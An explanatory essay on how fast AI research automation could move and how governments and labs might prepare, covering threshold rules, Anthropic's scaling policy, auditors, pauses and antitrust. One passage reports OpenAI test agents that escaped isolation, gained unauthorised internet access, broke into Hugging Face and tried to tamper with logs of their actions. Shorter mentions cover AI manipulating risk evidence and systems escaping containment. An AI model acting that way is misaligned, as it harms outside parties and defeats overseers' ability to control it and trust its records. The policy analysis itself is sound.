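The objection is weaker for AI that developers use themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies first use the relevant systems internally, so a large part of AI research could become automated without outsiders seeing it. The slow stages that Narayanan describes are much shorter inside these companies because the staff are experts, can change how they work without permission from a client or regulator, and get new models before anyone else.

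AI laboratories quickly adopted AI for their own work in 2026. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in early July and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures activity, not results, but if he is right, researchers had reorganised much of their daily work around a model before the public could use it.

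Internal use can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving about 1,200 agents whose hacking ability it had been testing. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another but coordinated over a makeshift message board and obtained internet access without authorisation. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. None of this required a product launch or customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could count the tests as deployment, but then deployment can begin inside the company, without the years of diffusion that their argument relies on.

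Some of the gravest risks could arise even if only one user had advanced AI. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. A state that used advanced AI in cyber operations might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, even if AI had hardly changed its schools, hospitals or offices.

The underlying disagreement is about where progress comes from. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops ASI in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI advances through repeated exchanges between research and real-world use. Narayanan's example is the driverless car, whose developers had to learn from how it performed on real roads. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in fields where feedback comes from patients, customers or courts, but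 AI research gets much of its feedback from experiments on the developer's own computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. In September 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. METR's finding that AI has probably accelerated Anthropic's progress counts against their view of how close the field was. It does not refute their thesis, since nobody has shown that self-improvement accelerates by itself or would overcome obstacles outside the laboratory.

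Different institutions therefore have to keep up with different things. A labour ministry, a school system or a medical regulator can mostly follow how AI is used in its own field, and may have years to do so. Security agencies and the regulators of AI developers have to follow what systems can do inside the laboratories, where a delay of months matters. Current law serves the second group poorly. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting frameworks, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

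## Could institutions prepare in advance, or slow the process down?

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of accepting that it was dangerous, because they already had the power to do so. Governments could similarly prepare for a fast transition by debating rules, passing them and hiring people to apply them before AGI arrives. They could also use AI to get through the remaining steps faster, or make AI developers slow down.

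### Rules that take effect at a threshold

A legislature can pass a rule today that applies only if a measurable event happens later. The rule needs a measure, a baseline to compare it with, someone to decide when a developer has crossed the threshold, and consequences that take effect without further debate. If the event never happens, the rule costs little more than the monitoring.

The most detailed example so far is a voluntary one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which calls for extra precautions once AI progress accelerates dramatically. This threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, so that the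 trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency normally triple each year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

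At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for misconduct by employees or AI systems. It also plans to pursue ambitious research into defending its models against the best-resourced attackers, and to publish risk reports that an independent expert reviews.

None of this automatically slows research. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The other is when every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. If several companies are close together and some are careless, which is at least as likely, the policy lets Anthropic decide whether to delay. Anthropic reasons that if only the careful developers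 stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

A company can also rewrite its own rules. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, acknowledges that Anthropic's 2026 policy moves away from "hard commitments", but adds that the company could always revise its earlier promises. A law would be harder to change and would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

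### Anthropic's threshold in practice

The threshold had its first serious test in 2026. METR thinks Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed it, but the company did not tell investors it had met the threshold until 10 November, almost four months later (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A delay that long would use up nearly two thirds of a six-month transition.

Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only when the report covers a model that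 crosses the threshold. Read literally, the policy did not require that review for the November decision.

A rule based on expected progress can take effect earlier than one based on measured progress, but forecasts are easier to dispute than measurements. A public rule would also need a more independent judge. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report, and both work for a company with a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

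The definition changed twice between February and July. At first it referred to AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, so in April it specified the pace of progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

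The July change makes sense for detecting an intelligence explosion, because steady progress may never accelerate. But if AI did nearly all the research at a steady pace, people might lose the ability to oversee it without the company ever crossing the threshold for speed.

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A law could deal with uncertain measurements in the same way, by applying its requirements whenever a developer cannot show that it is still below the threshold.

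Several thresholds with increasingly strict consequences would also help. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. On those figures, a rule requiring extra reporting at 1.5 times the earlier rate would probably have taken effect, a rule set at 2 times would still be in dispute, and a limit on research set at 3 times would probably not yet apply. Anthropic's policy allows for earlier thresholds with less demanding consequences but does not set any for AI research.

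A trigger also fails if a company doesn't keep its promises. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left them off for contractors' conversations until April 2026. Those eleven months are longer than some of the possible transitions from AGI to superintelligence that such safeguards would have to cover.

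### Using AI to speed up institutions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building AI tools that help people work out what is true and make deals and decisions. They want institutions to test these tools and use them widely before an intelligence explosion begins, and governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. They also want work to start now on institutions for new problems, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space.

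Some of this work cannot wait for better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people make them before the intelligence explosion. A country or company has good reason to agree to share the results while it might still lose the race, but much less reason once it has won.

AI could speed up several parts of government. It could draft a rule in many versions, check each for conflicts with existing law, and search for treaty terms that every side might accept. It could also read far more of a developer's records than human inspectors could. Anthropic tested an automated code reviewer on its past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its Claude website. That would be useful to an inspector, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds.

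Faster drafting can move the delay elsewhere. Once AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff had far more ideas than they could pursue. Ministers would have the same problem if AI drafted good bills faster than they could review them. Better forecasts would save time only if officials acted on them, so a government would do well to decide in advance which forecasts would require a response.

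Other steps take time because they are meant to involve people. American agencies typically give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. AI could summarise 100,000 comments overnight, but the people affected still need time to hear about the rule, understand it and organise. Courts have to hear both sides, and if both sides' lawyers use AI, judges may receive more claims and longer arguments. As Anthropic points out, even very advanced AI "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

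Legislators can shorten some fixed schedules without help from AI. In California, an ordinary law usually takes effect on 1 January of the following year, but an urgency law takes effect immediately if two thirds of each house vote for it. A government could prepare similar procedures for AI, with powers that expire unless the legislature renews them. Such powers would save months but make it easier for a government to avoid scrutiny.

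Trust between rival states is even harder to speed up. An AI system could draft a treaty in minutes, but neither government would have much reason to trust a system built by the other. Officials would have a similar problem at home if their advice came from the companies they regulated. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI reaches the threshold for automated research, it may produce much of the analysis used to assess its risks and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A regulator that relied on AI would therefore need independent ways to check it and people with enough time to do so.

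### Auditors, speed limits and shutdown options

Chan and colleagues want governments to see more of what happens inside AI companies, and to be able to slow automated research if necessary. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the 22 people who wrote the proposals, so the measures have some support inside the companies they would constrain.

They suggest that governments consider requiring developers to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their models improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Developers would also report how they oversee AI used in important research decisions, and any incidents inside the company. Independent evaluators could test new models before a company's own researchers use them, which would close a gap in laws that mainly cover public release.

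Auditors could also work inside the companies. Chan and colleagues compare them with the inspectors the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants and with the supervisors of national banks. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and drew heavily on data the company chose to share. An auditor who worked there all year and had a legal right to the data could notice a change much sooner. Congress could subpoena some of this information without a new law. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal.

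Chan and colleagues suggest slowing research by making further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or by limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. If getting from AGI to ASI takes six years of progress at the earlier rate, limiting progress to twice that rate would make the transition last at least three years, which is longer than most of the recent laws in Europe and the United States took. If it takes only three years of progress, the same limit would guarantee only 18 months, which is less than New York's RAISE Act took.

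It would be difficult to measure whether developers were obeying a limit on how fast AI improves, because they would benefit from low scores on capability tests. They could test their models badly or leave out the best ones. A regulator could instead limit the number of chips used for research, but it would have to keep lowering the limit, because the same chips can run more AIs doing research each year.

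Governments could also work with developers and data-centre operators on ways to pause specific research workloads, as Chan and colleagues suggest, so that a dangerous experiment could be stopped without cutting off every customer. Operators would need to tell research from other work on the same chips. High-risk systems could run on networks with no connection to the internet, which would make it harder for them to escape or be stolen. These options depend on equipment and agreements being in place beforehand.

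A developer can also limit the skills of its models, as Anthropic has done with AI-development skills in its 5.2 models. Limiting the version customers use makes it harder for other companies to automate their research with it, but doesn't slow the developer if its own staff have an unrestricted version. Competitors could also switch to another company's model, so these limits wouldn't slow AI progress much unless the whole industry adopted them.

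Anthropic has said it doesn't plan to let Claude design and build later frontier models without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. According to a Chinese news report by Yang (2026), the company is considering adding rules that would preserve human control to its policy. Such rules would slow research more as AI improved, because the time people spent understanding each model would become a larger share of the development cycle.

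### A slowdown that others can verify

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way it could verify. This would require several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

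Anthropic admits that it would be hard even to detect a developer that broke the agreement. A training run uses ordinary computing equipment and is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified difficult agreements before, including the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, but the necessary inspection methods and trust took decades to build.

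The offer commits Anthropic to little while nobody can meet its conditions. Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the offer (Fortune, 2026). According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company accepts embedded evaluators in its stock-market filing but says that pacing development has to be an industry-wide effort. It also says that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, and it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Those obligations would make a long pause very expensive.

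Companies that coordinate a slowdown may also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed such an agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

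Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use a broad exemption to weaken competition in the name of safety. But a law requiring every developer to slow down would not require an agreement between companies, and neither would one company's decision to stop.

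A pause would also have to cover data centres. If developers stopped improving their software for a year before AGI while their computing capacity continued to grow fourfold, they would have four times as much spare hardware when AGI arrived. If hardware sets the pace, Burtsev's formula implies that the interval between AGI and ASI would then be a year shorter. Institutions would have an extra year to prepare for AGI but less time to react afterwards. Limiting data-centre construction as well would keep the interval from shrinking, but at a much greater cost to the companies and their investors.

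### The case against slowing down

Competition is the most common objection. A slowdown in the United States alone would help developers in other countries, and the least careful companies might take the lead if they ignored it. Anthropic says that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads. This is a serious objection to one company or country stopping alone, but a weaker one to reporting or embedded auditors, which would take little of a large company's research effort.

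Delay also harms everyone who would benefit from better AI. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. A six-month slowdown would probably postpone a cure by about six months, which matters a great deal to someone who is dying. A pause with no agreed way to end could do far more harm, so the conditions for lifting it are as important as those for starting it.

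Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules for slowing research could let a government hold back every company except one it favoured. Doing nothing carries a similar risk, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence might have more power than any existing check could contain. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to keep frontier AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one group to take control, but more countries and companies would then have to agree to any slowdown.

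Finally, the explosion may never happen. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on automated AI research, considers a laboratory whose algorithms normally improve by 400% a year. It suggests that with ten times as many researchers, the rate might rise to 800%, or only 480%, and is unlikely to reach 4,000%. METR's estimate has since made 480% less plausible, at least for Anthropic, but it did not show that progress would keep accelerating.

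The essay argues that policymakers should stay calm, but that automated research will justify targeted policy whichever outcome occurs. Reporting rules and on-site auditors are good examples, because they would impose little burden if progress stayed steady and would provide earlier warning if it didn't. A general pause is much harder to justify before there is evidence of an explosion. Shutdown procedures and methods for verifying a slowdown take years to develop, so governments would have to start before knowing whether they will need them.
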